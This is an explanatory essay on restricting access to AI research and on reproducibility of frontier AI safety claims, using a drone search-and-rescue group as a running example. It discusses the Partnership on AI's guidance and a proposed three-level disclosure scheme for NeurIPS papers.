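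Vetting takes time that small groups may not have. If 50 people apply and each application takes three hours, the group loses almost four working weeks, perhaps after the student who wrote the bridge has left. The group also has to decide what to check. The Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be a researcher, and that vetting such claims can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. Checking for a university email address is quick, but it turns away a volunteer mountain-rescue team and lets in any student with bad intentions. Asking for a named person who will be responsible for the drones would be fairer but slower.

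Restricting access can also protect the wrong thing. The Partnership on AI describes a scenario in which a company claims to restrict its work for safety but really wants to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders often can't tell which motive is real, as with the poker agent Pluribus. In another scenario, an organization misjudges which parts are safe to publish, and a student uses them to reconstruct the rest. The drone group could make this mistake if the simulator's documentation described the bridge's commands in detail.

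The Partnership on AI doesn't expect restrictions to last forever. Restrictions make misuse less convenient and give other people time to prepare, so an author should decide in advance when to reconsider them. The Partnership's guide suggests releasing the work when another group is about to publish something similar. That is sensible for a single release, but it has the same weakness as using a competitor's model as the baseline, because two groups could each cite the other to justify releasing their work. A fixed review date, which the guide also suggests, avoids this problem.

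### Results that nobody can rerun

The drone group's field trials depend on the bridge, so most readers couldn't repeat them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, which discusses published claims that a highly capable general model is safe enough, for example because it falls below a danger threshold. Such claims can influence governments and buyers, yet developers routinely withhold the prompts, scoring rules and other material that outsiders would need to check them. In most of machine learning, more important claims face stronger demands for evidence, but Vishwarupe and colleagues think the reverse is often true in safety research.

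There is some evidence for the complaint. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims in public disclosures from 12 model developers and found that only 21%, about 13 claims, could be verified directly from the information released with them. The sample is small and the rubric was made for the audit, so the exact figure matters less than how low it is.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would not force anyone to publish dangerous files. They propose three levels of disclosure:

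| Level | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and no conclusion that a model is safe to release |

Authors would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to evaluate it and the level they want. They would also specify the exact model version they tested and the test conditions. Reviewers could challenge the chosen level, and NeurIPS would label accepted papers accordingly.

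Most simulation studies fall outside the proposal, because a small policy trained in a game isn't a highly capable general model. But it would cover any paper that reports an evaluation of autonomous hacking, whatever the paper's main finding. It would therefore seem to cover RangeFactory, whose developers tested four language models as attackers and restricted access to the recordings.

Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves raise the strongest objection, which is that the confidential panel may not work. Few people are qualified to serve on it, and some have ties to the companies whose claims they would be checking. The panel would also receive the material that developers most want to keep from leaking. The proposed answer is to choose unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, give them fixed terms, log their access and exclude anyone who has collaborated with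 the authors in the past five years. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The pilot would handle at most five papers per conference cycle.

Even a good panel can't replace public replication. Five to seven people would examine the evidence once, before publication, whereas anyone can find a mistake in open code years later. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow only a qualified conclusion after confidential review. They hold that authors should make weaker claims when outsiders can check less of the work, which seems right even if the panel is never set up.

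The drone group could follow that principle without a panel. Suppose its paper reports that the real drones found 18 of 20 volunteers hidden in a forest. The group could give the bridge to an independent laboratory, ask it to repeat the trial, and publish the result even if the drones did worse. If no laboratory agrees, the group should base the paper's main claim on the simulated searches, which anyone can rerun, and present the forest trial as a demonstration.
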